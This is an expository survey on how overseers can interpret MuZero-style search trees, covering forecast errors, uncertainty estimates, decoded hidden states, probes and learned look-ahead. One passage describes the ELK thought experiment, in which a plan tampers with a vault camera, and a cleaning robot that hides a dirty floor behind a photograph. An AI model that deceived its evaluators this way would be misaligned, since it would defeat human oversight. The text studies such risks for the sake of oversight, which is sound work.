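An overseer who wants to know why an agent took action A rather than action B has to look at the branch for B. If the agent seldom takes B in such situations, the training data contains few examples of what follows it, so the numbers in that branch are likely to be less accurate than those in the branch for A. They may also come from only a few simulations. The problem is smaller if B was a close alternative with, say, 45 per cent of the visits, because the agent probably takes similar actions often enough for the model to have learned what they lead to.

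Overrated actions are also more likely to be corrected than underrated ones. A learning agent is likely to take an action its model overrates, receive less reward than predicted and train on the result. It tends to avoid actions the model underrates, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct the error, and a good action can look bad in the search tree for a long time.

This correction requires the agent to act and keep learning, so any action still overrated when training stops stays overrated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that search may then repeatedly choose branches where the model is optimistic and the real environment is dangerous. It recommends checking the accuracy of predicted values at each depth. An overseer with a simulator could do this by playing out a sample of imagined paths and comparing the real rewards with the predicted ones. The findings of He and colleagues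 suggest sorting the results by depth and by how likely the agent is to take each path, since an average over all paths could hide large errors in the rejected branches.

### Wrong forecasts and the agent's reasons

One might object that a forecast's accuracy doesn't matter to someone who wants to understand the agent. If MuZero rejected B because B's search value was 3, that value affected the decision even if the correct value was 8. Similarly, a driver's mistaken belief that a road is closed still explains why they took a detour.

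A search value is part of the computation that produced the action, so it can be good evidence about that computation even when it is poor evidence about the world. But an overseer usually wants to know more than the value, and an explanation of the action in terms of future events can go wrong when the forecast of those events is false.

Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel. A short route through a crowded hall takes three actions, and a long route around it takes six. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the long route 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9. The robot has rarely used the hall, and its model wrongly predicts a long delay there. The short route therefore gets a search value of 3, and the robot takes the long one.

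The robot rejected the short route through the hall because its model predicted a delay that would not have occurred. The overseer sees values of 3 and 5.9 and replays the short route in a simulator to find out what is wrong with it. In the simulator, the robot pushes past several people, so the overseer wrongly concludes that it avoided the hall to keep from bumping into them. The reward contains no penalty for bumping into people, and the model never predicted that it would happen. Once the robot has learned that the hall is quick, it will go through the crowd.

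Replaying an imagined path shows what the actions would do in the real world, but it shows what the agent predicted only to the extent that the model is accurate along that path. For an action the agent often takes, the simulated and predicted rewards should roughly agree for the first few steps. For a rejected action they may not, and in MuZero the overseer can't tell from the hidden state which events the model represented, if it represented any.

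To check whether a forecast is accurate, the overseer can carry out the actions in a simulator and compare the rewards with those predicted. The overseer can test whether the forecast affected the decision by changing it and running the search again. If raising the value of the short route from 3 to 8.1 makes the robot choose it, the low value made a difference. If the robot still takes the long route, something else, such as a strong prior, was enough to produce that choice.

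In the example, the value of 3 fails the first test but passes the second. It is therefore correct to say that the robot predicted little reward from the hall, but not that it avoided the hall because people were there, even though people were present and the value was low. To support that explanation, the overseer would have to show that the predicted value depends on the people, for example by removing them from the observation and checking whether the value rises.

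### Adding an uncertainty estimate to every node

MuZero's tree doesn't show which forecasts rest on experience and which are extrapolations. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) adds this information by giving every node an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as well as a value. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data rather than randomness in the environment.

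The method first measures how novel each step is. In small environments, it can count how often the agent has taken a given action in a given state. In larger ones, it can use two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to match the first network's outputs on the agent's past experience. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar inputs, so the size of the difference measures novelty. The agent's network also has an additional output that learns to predict the uncertainty that will accumulate after each state, much as the value output predicts future reward. This prediction may be unreliable in unfamiliar states, so a high novelty score overrides it.

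The search then carries uncertainty up the tree alongside the return:

variance of the return = variance of the reward + γ² × variance of the return from the next node

In an example path of two imagined actions with γ = 0.9, the predicted rewards have variances of 0.01 and 0.04, and the network value at the end has a variance of 1. The variance of the return is then 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.04 + 0.6561 × 1 = 0.70, or a standard deviation of 0.84. This formula assumes that the errors along a path are independent. Oren and colleagues also give a more cautious version, which adds the standard deviations instead.

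The uncertainty of an action is the average of the standard deviations from all the simulations that passed through it. If one simulation has a standard deviation of 0.84 and three others have 0.2, the average is (0.84 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.36. Treating the four returns as independent would give 0.23, which would keep shrinking with further simulations. Averaging means an action doesn't become more certain just because the search visits it more often.

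During exploration, the search replaces Q in its selection formula with Q + βσ, where σ is the uncertainty and β is its weight. A positive β makes the agent more likely to try unfamiliar actions. Oren and colleagues tested this in Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step, going either left or right, and finds the reward only in the bottom right-hand corner. On a 40 by 40 grid, an agent that moves at random has less than one chance in 500 billion of reaching the reward.

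| States in the tree | Use of uncertainty | Runs that found the reward | Average steps until they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real states, as in AlphaZero | Carried through the search | 94% of 35 | 10,539 |
| Real states, as in AlphaZero | Estimated without search | 91% of 35 | 22,801 |
| Real states, as in AlphaZero | None | 0% of 20 | – |
| MuZero's hidden states | Carried through the search | 100% of 23 | 14,339 |
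| MuZero's hidden states | Estimated without search | 57% of 21 | 29,945 |
| MuZero's hidden states | None | 0% of 20 | – |
| Hidden states trained to match the real ones | Carried through the search | 95% of 20 | 15,241 |
| Hidden states trained to match the real ones | Estimated without search | 85% of 20 | 22,497 |
| Hidden states trained to match the real ones | None | 0% of 20 | – |

Carrying uncertainty through the search cut the average number of steps by about a third to a half. The method also helped AlphaZero write short programs in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, when only a correct program earned a reward. On the harder of two tasks, copying the input to the output, AlphaZero needed far fewer attempts with the method than without it.

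The uncertainty estimate would help an overseer tell whether a low value reflects poor results or little experience. If the robot's tree listed the short route at 3 with an uncertainty of 4, and the long route at 5.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3, the overseer would know that the robot had little experience of the hall and that the 3 might be far off. If the short route's uncertainty were 0.3 instead, that would suggest the robot had tried the hall often and done badly there.

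The uncertainty estimate σ mainly shows how far to trust the forecast. With β = 0, the search ignores uncertainty when it selects actions, so a high σ can't explain a choice. Oren and colleagues proposed a negative β for more cautious agents but did not test it. Such an agent might reject an action because it is unfamiliar, so an overseer would have to log Q and σ separately to tell a poor forecast from an uncertain one.

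The results are less encouraging for MuZero than the table suggests. In the runs with MuZero's own hidden states, the program used the real environment to measure novelty. A simulator followed every action in the search, and a counter recorded how often the agent had taken that action in the real state. An overseer with such a simulator could read the real states directly. The runs with hidden states trained to match the real ones didn't need the real environment for this, but that training removes much of what makes MuZero's states hard to read.

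If the representation function gives a corridor with a vase the same hidden state as an empty one, a novelty measure based on ordinary hidden states will rate the path as familiar even if the agent has never seen a vase. Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, since a network can make systematic errors on familiar inputs. Oren and colleagues assume that predictions are right on average, and they note that their formal guarantee no longer holds for learned dynamics. As a cautious substitute, they suggest treating everything after the first unfamiliar step as maximally uncertain. An overseer could apply the same rule when reading a search tree.

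*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) applies similar ideas to language models. It scores each reasoning step several times with parts of the scoring network randomly switched off, and uses the spread of the scores to decide where to search further.

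## Turning hidden states back into pictures

In the last robot example, an overseer could read a value of 3 for the hall but could not see what event the model had predicted there. One remedy is a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a board or a screen. Several groups have built decoders for MuZero, and one has used them to draw the nodes of a search tree. What we can infer from such a picture depends on how the researchers trained the decoder and on whether the hidden states inside a tree resemble those computed from real observations.

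### Two routes to the same moment

MuZero can compute the hidden state for a given moment by encoding real observations with the representation function h, as it does at the root of the search tree, or by unrolling the dynamics function g from an earlier moment, as it does everywhere else in the tree.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) found that the two routes give different results. The researchers trained small MuZero agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough to climb the hill on the right. Position and velocity describe the car completely, and the hidden state had only four numbers, so they could plot most of what it contained.

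The encoded states formed a bent and stretched copy of the grid of positions and velocities, although nothing in the loss required this. Two situations with nearly the same position and velocity lay far apart in the copy if one was much closer to the goal in time. The researchers repeatedly saw the unrolled states leave this copy and pass through a different region, although they started from the same encoded state. MuZero's loss does not penalize this gap between encoded and unrolled states. In a blog post on the project, de Vries and Voskuil add that the values along the two paths were nevertheless similar.

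A decoder or probe fitted only to encoded states may therefore fail at every node below the root, even where the value is right.

The model was still useful despite the drift. In a further test, the agents saw the car's real state only at fixed intervals and relied on unrolled states in between. All of them still solved Mountain Car when they saw the real state every 10 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only 3 steps.

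### The joint loss

De Vries and colleagues tried adding two terms to MuZero's loss. A consistency loss, also used in some of MuZero's successors, pulls each unrolled state towards the encoded one. A reconstruction loss compares the real observation with a decoder's output for the unrolled state. Both kept the unrolled states closer to the encoded ones, the consistency loss more so. Both also made the agents learn Mountain Car faster, though the final performance was the same. Neither helped in Cart Pole, where rewards are frequent. With a consistency loss and four-number hidden states, one agent still solved Mountain Car when it observed the car only every 200 steps, the length of a full episode, but this result comes from a single training run.

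The most detailed study of decoded states combines the two additions. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained their agents on

L = L_MuZero + λ_d · Σ D(oₜ₊ₖ, d(sₖ)) + λ_c · Σ C(h(oₜ₊ₖ), sₖ).

L_MuZero is the ordinary loss for policy, value and reward. The model reaches state sₖ after k unrolled steps, d is the decoder, and D measures how far the decoded picture is from the real observation. C measures how far the unrolled state is from the encoded one. The first sum runs from k = 0 to 5 and the second from 1 to 5. The weights λ_d and λ_c set how much each added term contributes to the loss. For example, with λ_d = 25, a picture error of 0.02 adds 0.5.

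Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce this sum, so an error in the picture changes h and g as well as the decoder.

### Five games with a decoder

Guei and colleagues trained one such agent for each of five games: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (where the first to place five stones in a row wins) on a 15 by 15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The agents were small by DeepMind's standards and trained for 60,000 steps, with 16 simulations per move in the board games and 18 in Atari. For the board games, they set λ_d to 1 and left out the consistency loss. For Atari, where the pictures are harder to learn, they set λ_d to 25 and λ_c to 1. The Atari agent received the last eight screens, but its decoder had to produce only the current one.

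They also trained a version of each agent without a decoder and compared how well the two played.

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The 89-point lead in Go corresponds to winning about 62 per cent of games, but the decoder probably didn't cause it. When the researchers trained Go agents with eight combinations of the two weights, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 without any clear trend. They concluded that the decoder made no significant difference to playing strength overall.

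The decoded pictures were best for positions like those in the agents' latest games, with stones in the right places on the boards and most outlines on the Atari screens matching the originals. But the ball was missing in Breakout, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. For positions from the first games of training, which the finished network no longer encountered, the decoder put blurry stones on empty points and left out bricks in Breakout, ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong.

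A hidden state can contain information about an object that is missing from the decoded picture, as the ball in Breakout shows. An agent that scores 359 must be returning the ball, and its actions all depend on the hidden state at the root, so that state must contain something about where the ball is or where it will land. The decoder's loss gives little weight to such a small object. If the ball covers 4 pixels of a 96 by 96 screen, leaving it out affects 0.04 per cent of the picture.

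The decoded pictures got worse as the model unrolled further, with boards clear for a few steps but blurry after 20. In Atari, errors appeared sooner and affected small or moving things most, such as the score display, the paddle, Pacman, the ghosts and the ball. Guei and colleagues also unrolled whole games from the first move and compared the sequence of decoded pictures with the real one. In Go and Gomoku, the two sequences stayed close until the end, despite individual mistakes. In Atari, they stayed close only when the researchers restarted the unrolling from a real observation five steps earlier, which is the furthest the model was unrolled in training. He and colleagues found that reward predictions also got worse with more unrolling.

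In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps. In Go, they rose and fell from move to move because the model predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's.

### A Gomoku tree, node by node

Guei and colleagues then decoded a search tree from a game of Gomoku. Beside each node they drew the true board, obtained by playing out the moves, and the board that the decoder produced from the hidden state. All values are from Black's point of view.

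The root, R, is the current position. Nodes A, B, D and E are reached by legal moves, and their decoded boards match the true ones.

Node C is reached by placing a stone on an occupied point, an illegal move that MuZero's search can make below the root. No Gomoku position corresponds to C, and the board decoded from it is blurred.

At node F, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, which could never happen in a real game. The decoded board is blurred again, but the value estimate still correctly indicates a win for Black. Someone who set up the moves on a board and saw five white stones in a row could easily misread this branch as a danger to Black.

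Nodes G, H and I also come after the end of the game. Their pictures are blurred too, and their values are all higher than E's, with I the highest. The prediction that Black wins gets stronger as the nodes get further from any real position.

Such nodes are common near the end of a game, especially in large searches, which run out of legal moves to try. To find out how long the values stay right, Guei and colleagues unrolled 500 games from the first move to the last, then for another 100 steps. The values matched the result of the game for about 10 steps past the end.

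This may depend on the value target used in training. In the loss that Guei and colleagues give, the target in a board game is the final result. DeepMind's pseudocode sets the target to 0 once a game is over, so the values of an agent trained that way might fall towards 0 in the same branch. An overseer would need to know which target the developers used before interpreting a drop.

Blur in the pictures can help identify hidden states that have no counterpart in the game. It appeared for such states at nodes C and F to I, while the value gave no sign of the problem. But blur doesn't prove that a state has no counterpart, because legal positions also blur when they are many steps ahead or of an unfamiliar kind.

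### How value errors average out

MuZero plays well even though so many states in its search trees are inaccurate. Guei and colleagues point to averaging as an explanation, since a search value is the mean of many returns and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

To measure this, they compared the network's values for unrolled and encoded states along the same games, first one state at a time and then averaged over 15 or 30 consecutive steps. In the board games, a search tree with 400 simulations has an average depth of about 15 steps.

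In Go, the errors of single values grew with unrolling, but the averaged values were much more accurate. Gomoku was similar, and its errors settled at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the model's errors go in the same direction each time. Such errors can still be harmless, because if the model overrates every action by the same amount, the ranking of the actions stays the same.

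The paper also gives a theoretical argument. Write each network value as μ + δ, where μ is the correct value of the action and δ is the error. After n visits, the average is

μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n.

If the second part goes to zero as n grows, a search with UCT, an older selection formula without priors, still ends up choosing the best action. The argument is sound but depends on that condition, which Guei and colleagues base on measurements along moves from real games. However, a search tree also contains moves the agent seldom makes, for which He and colleagues found larger errors. KataGo's errors against its adversary, for example, did not cancel.

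The last experiment varied the number of simulations. Go and Gomoku agents played better with more simulations, while the Pong agent's score stayed the same because it was already nearly the best possible. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suspect that errors from long unrolling accumulate and eventually mislead the search. One check suggested for low visit counts was to repeat the search with more simulations, but in a game like Breakout the larger search may be less reliable.

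### What joint training changes

In Guei and colleagues' agents, the decoder helped to shape the hidden states it decodes, so a decoded node is not simply a picture of what the agent predicts.

If the delivery robot were trained with a decoder that reconstructs its camera images, training would push its hidden states toward recording a visible vase, as it does in a Dreamer agent. Then the decoded branch for the right-hand corridor may well show a broken vase. An overseer could learn something about this robot from that image, but it isn't evidence that a robot trained without the decoder would represent the vase at all.

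The experiments with different weights support this caution, because they show that agents of about equal strength can yield good or bad pictures depending on the weight the researchers chose. In Breakout, the decoded screens were mostly wrong when the weight λ_d was 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, and the consistency loss made them clearer still. The scores stayed between 331 and 384 with no trend. In Go, weights below 1 led to misplaced stones in a ko, a situation in which the rules forbid an immediate recapture.

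A reconstruction loss can change the model without changing the agent's final strength. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, had earlier added one to MuZero in five environments. Final performance was much the same, but the agents began to improve sooner in four of the five. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, a variant that used search only to produce training targets earned some reward with the extra loss and none without it. They concluded that reconstruction makes the model more faithful to the environment.

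Extra losses can also change how an agent handles new situations. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), a reconstruction loss and two other extra losses improved MuZero's scores on levels it had not seen in training, across a set of video games. The benefit was small with 10 training levels and large with 100 or more.

When data is scarce, a decoder may make the agent worse. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, Popovici (2025) trained MuZero on about 100,000 steps of each game, roughly two hours of play. One version had a consistency loss, one had a reconstruction loss, and one had neither. Both losses had a weight of 2. The table gives average scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

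| Game | Runs per version | Neither | Consistency loss | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | 7.4 (2.9 to 12.1) | 12.1 (6.5 to 16.8) | 8.4 (3.3 to 13.3) |
| Breakout | 5 | 66 (43 to 101) | 88 (71 to 105) | 45 (35 to 54) |
| Ms. Pacman | 5 | 923 (786 to 1,043) | 649 (547 to 766) | 644 (549 to 741) |

The only clear result is for Ms. Pacman, where both losses made the agent worse. Most of the other intervals overlap, and a single run with a score of 135 raised the Breakout average for plain MuZero. Results varied widely with the loss weights, but without a clear trend. With reconstruction, the average in Pong was −3.5 at a weight of 0.5, 8.4 at 2, 3.3 at 8 and 8.0 at 16. Popovici suggests that reconstruction did worse than consistency because predicting every pixel is harder. Even in Pong, the decoded ball and paddle had visible flaws at the end of training.

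An overseer who helps design the agent may accept this drawback. If the developers deploy the agent that was trained jointly with the decoder, the pictures at least come from the agent in use. Joint training cannot be used to study an agent that already exists, because it would produce a different agent.

### Pictures from a frozen network

The alternative is to freeze the trained network and then fit a decoder or probe to its hidden states. The network can't adapt to the decoder, so whatever the decoder recovers was already in those states. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero this way.

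Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from two hours of play and uses a consistency loss. They froze two networks, one trained with that loss and one, close to MuZero, trained without it, and fitted a decoder to each. Both decoders reproduced the current screen well. For unrolled states, the decoder for the network with the loss produced recognizable screens, while the other failed from the first unrolled step.

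Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift between encoded and unrolled states, the same drift that de Vries and colleagues saw in Mountain Car. If that's right, the unrolled states may still contain the information in a form the decoder couldn't extract, and a separate decoder fitted to those states might recover it. Neither this failure nor the missing ball in Breakout proves that the information is absent from the hidden state.

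Researchers now commonly fit decoders to frozen networks when studying other world models (learned models of an environment). *H-JEPA* (2026) freezes its model before fitting any probe and uses its decoder only for visualization. *DINO-WM* (2024) also trains its decoder separately, and reports that the agent performed worse when the decoder's loss was allowed to influence the predictions. The model in *LeWorldModel* (2026) learns without any reconstruction loss, yet a decoder could recover more of the scene from its states as training went on. Hidden states can therefore retain much more than their loss requires, which gives some reason to hope that they retain the vase too. However, none of these models is MuZero, and their losses require more than reward, value and policy.

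### Guesses and unused details

A sharp picture decoded from a frozen network can still mislead, because the decoder learns what observations usually look like and fills in details missing from the hidden state. For example, the boundary lines in Pong are the same in every frame, so a decoder could draw them perfectly even if the hidden state contained no information.

In *Do You Remember?* (2026), a decoder produced blurred faces from the internal states of a language model, with a recognizable outline, neck and skin tone. A controlled experiment later showed that these features came from what the decoder had learned about faces, not from the states. Such guessing helps most with backgrounds. In *MotionJEPA* (2026), the images decoded from one model often showed the static scene well but recovered the moving objects that mattered for the task only weakly. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes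 World Models Stronger* (2026), some agents' decoded images showed a relevant object at one step and lost it at the next, although the scene had not changed.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a detail in a reconstructed image, such as a cyst in a medical scan, is supported by the input data. The user replaces the detail with a realistic alternative and checks whether the altered image would fit the same data. If it would, the detail may have come from the decoder. An overseer of a Ms. Pacman agent could run a similar test by erasing a ghost from the real screen and encoding the result. If the decoded image still shows the ghost, its appearance there doesn't depend on the ghost being on the screen. To test a node deeper in the search tree, the overseer would unroll the same actions from both the original and the edited root.

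Probes also need a control. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They fitted probes to the frozen network to detect nine patterns that Hex players learn. They then fitted the same kind of probe to boards whose cells they had rearranged in one fixed way. These boards contained the same information, but the patterns no longer meant anything in the game. The researchers counted only accuracy above that of the control probes as evidence that the network encoded a pattern.

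Even a detail that passes such tests may play no part in the agent's choice. The robot's state might record the broken vase without that record affecting the value or the policy prior. Lovering and colleagues therefore also built positions that the Hex agent could win only by responding correctly to a pattern. By the end of training, the agent could respond correctly to all the patterns that help a player connect. They caution that they did not test whether misreading a pattern causes a mistake in play.

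*LeWorldModel* gives an example where more readable hidden states did not lead to better planning. In a task with two rooms, probes recovered the agent's physical state from the model's hidden states at least as well as from a rival model's, but the rival planned better.

### When the observation itself misleads

Even a perfect decoder that added nothing of its own would return the observation the agent would receive, and that observation can be wrong about the world.

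Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raise this concern in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They describe an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, people judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a search picks the actions whose video looks best. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond, but tampers with the camera so that it still shows one, leads to the same predicted video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

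A decoded MuZero tree has the same weakness. If the cleaning robot from the earlier example put a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, the correct decoded picture would show a clean floor.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the vault's model must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera shows afterwards. They want a second network, the reporter, to read that information from the model's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases where people know the answer, but a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the video would do as well on those cases as one that translates what the model represents about the diamond.

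Suppose people label 1,000 cases correctly. Both reporters get all 1,000 right, and they disagree only when tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the answer matters. If people are fooled in one case and mislabel it, the honest reporter scores 999 and the other still scores 1,000. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would produce the honest reporter anyway, but they worry that nothing in the training guarantees it. The same ambiguity affects any probe for "the floor is clean" if its labels come from people looking at camera images.

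The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists among its honourable mentions a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical observations. The diamond is safe in one world, while in the other someone has hacked the camera. A reporter that imitates human judgement must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers respond to the difference between the worlds.

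With MuZero, this can work only if the hidden state reflects the difference. Two roots with the same observations have the same hidden state, so no probe can tell them apart. The robot's state could still record the photograph if earlier observations show it being placed, or if placing it is among the actions on the imagined path. But plain MuZero, unlike the vault's model, doesn't have to predict video. If the photograph doesn't affect reward, value or policy, the hidden state may contain no information about it for a reporter to find.

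## Whether the tree explains the action

A decoder may show an overseer what a node stands for, but the node helps explain the agent's action only if it influenced the choice.

### A record that is part of the cause

The best argument for using the tree to explain an action is that the agent acts on it. MuZero draws its action from the visit counts at the root, so different counts would have given the actions different probabilities. By contrast, an explanation that a person or a second program gives afterwards can be wrong without changing the decision.

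The tree also helps predict what the agent will do after its current move. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained MuZero on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The network was right 40 per cent of the time when it was given only the current board and action. When it was also given the most visited path in MuZero's tree, it was right 87 per cent of the time, even though MuZero runs a new search at every step and can abandon that path.

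Unlike DeepMind's MuZero, theirs also learned to predict the screen, so the path included pictures of future boards. A path of ordinary hidden states might help less.

Predicting an action accurately also does not show what caused it. Chung and colleagues made even better predictions for two agents that do not search, by running them in an accurate learned model of the game. The simulated moves matched the real ones but did not cause them. The case that the tree explains the action therefore rests on the tree's role in computing it, and the 87 per cent figure adds little.

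### Choices that the network settles first

The tree can produce an action without containing the reasons for it. The search gets its priors and value estimates from a neural network, and either can determine the choice before the search has compared many actions.

In the earlier two-action example, A had a prior of 0.9 and the lower search value, and it received 41 visits in a search of 50 simulations. The search selected A, but the prior is the only number in the tree that favours it, and the tree does not record how the network computed that prior.

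The network's value estimates can also decide the choice of move. Suppose the network gives the position after move A a value of 0.7 and the position after move B a value of 0.1. After 800 simulations, the search values are 0.68 and 0.12. The gap that decides the choice was already present after the network had evaluated each position once. An overseer who looks in the tree for what makes A good finds only a value of 0.7 at its node and values near 0.7 at the nodes below it.

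How much this matters in practice depends on how often the search changes what the agent would have done anyway.

### What search added in eight tasks

In 2020, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* measured how much search contributes to MuZero on eight tasks. Three were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a simplified Pacman with randomly generated mazes. Sokoban and 9x9 Go were chosen because people think of them as planning problems. The other three tasks were controlling a simulated pendulum (Acrobot), making a simulated cheetah run and making a simulated humanoid stand.

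MuZero uses search to produce the policy targets that the prior learns to imitate, to choose actions during training games, and to choose actions after training. The researchers trained versions that used full search for only some of these purposes. Versions that didn't use full search for the targets computed them by looking one step ahead. Versions that didn't use search to act sampled their actions from the prior. The researchers scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

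| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Search for both, none after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Go, 9 by 9 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
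| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A version that used one-step look-ahead for the targets and no search for acting had a median of 46.7. Search during training accounts for most of the increase from 46.7 to 100.

The last column matters most to an overseer because its agents choose every action directly from the prior after training. In six of the eight tasks, they keep at least 87 per cent of MuZero's strength, so the agent can do nearly as well there without building a tree. Search may still change individual choices in these tasks, since two players of the same strength can prefer different moves. The exceptions are Acrobot and Go. In Go, MuZero won 72 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but only 40 per cent when it played directly from the prior.

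In a separate experiment on all the tasks except Go, the researchers varied only how trained agents searched. The usual amount of search, between 10 and 50 simulations, raised scores by 7.4 points compared with no search. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual amount. Searching with the exact simulator instead of the learned model, at 25 simulations or more, raised the median by only about 2 points, so errors in the model are not the main reason search added so little.

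Tree depth mattered less than one might expect. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the trees to two steps during training, the resulting prior was still reasonably good, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in those two games, in Ms. Pacman and in Acrobot, but hurt in Minipacman. Except in Go, using the selection formula throughout the tree made no difference compared with using it only at the root and drawing later actions from the prior. If a log shows an imagined path of twelve steps, the last ten may therefore have contributed nothing to the choice, even though the path looks like a detailed plan. An overseer can check this by cutting the tree off at two steps and searching again.

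Breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, had the most drastic effect. Scores collapsed with any amount of it. This search tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and the agent then takes the action with the highest value. Sokoban has five actions in this version, so after five simulations the search has one network value for each action, and the agent picks the largest. That agent did far worse than one that just followed its prior.

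The collapse also happened with the exact simulator, so the learned model did not cause it. Hamrick and colleagues attribute it to errors in the value function for actions that the agent seldom takes. Picking the highest value favours the action with the most overestimated value. Their breadth-first search also passed the highest value up the tree instead of the average, so the missing prior may not account for the whole drop.

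An agent that acted on the values alone would have played badly, which counts against treating the values as the agent's reasons and the prior as a shortcut that saves time. The agent's choices are good partly because of the prior, which contains no forecast that an overseer could check.

### Longer searches, and where the benefit goes

Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar contrast between Go and video games. Longer searches kept improving MuZero's play in Go. In Atari, the gains levelled off and then shrank a little, and the prior alone played well. They suggest the prior had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

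The reasons for a strong prior may have been in earlier search trees. During training, searches may have found that an action worked well in many similar situations, and the network then learned to propose it directly. Those trees were for other situations, and the program did not keep them. The tree for the current move therefore contains the resulting prior but not the comparisons that produced it.

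Part of MuZero's search may also happen inside the hidden states. In Go, MuZero slightly outplayed AlphaZero, although its network used only 16 residual blocks (groups of layers) per node, compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may be caching its computation in the tree, so that each use of the dynamics function deepens the analysis from earlier nodes.

AlphaZero evaluates every position from scratch. In MuZero, a hidden state five steps below the root has passed through 96 blocks, 16 in the representation function and 16 more for each step. The value at that node could therefore draw on a long computation that appears in the tree only as six vectors and a few numbers. The suggestion that it does rests on the programs' relative playing strength, which other differences between them could explain. Testing it would require looking inside the network.

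### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers have studied the internal representations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's design. Its network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares in every layer, so they can examine which square's vector holds a given piece of information.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy prior without search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. Finding the knight move seems to require looking ahead to the rook move.

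For each puzzle, the researchers also ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the vector for one square from that run into the original run. If the network's answer got worse, the overwritten vector must have held information the answer depended on. Overwriting the tenth-layer vector for the square where White's second move would land cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent on average. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

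The paper also reports a component that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. A probe could read the later move from the network's vectors with 92 per cent accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh is weak. The network also considers more than one line. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered to one winning line, the network often switched to another.

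A Leela search tree would record all this as a single prior. Schrittwieser's comparison of the prior to a quick glance at the board fits a network like this poorly, because its "glance" can include a short calculation with a sacrifice, a reply and a checkmate. Jenner and colleagues drew this evidence from puzzles they chose because solving them requires calculation, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

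The calculation doesn't always determine the prior, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each of its layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move higher. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of them the network chose a quiet move instead. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was present in these puzzles too. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal vectors so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of them.

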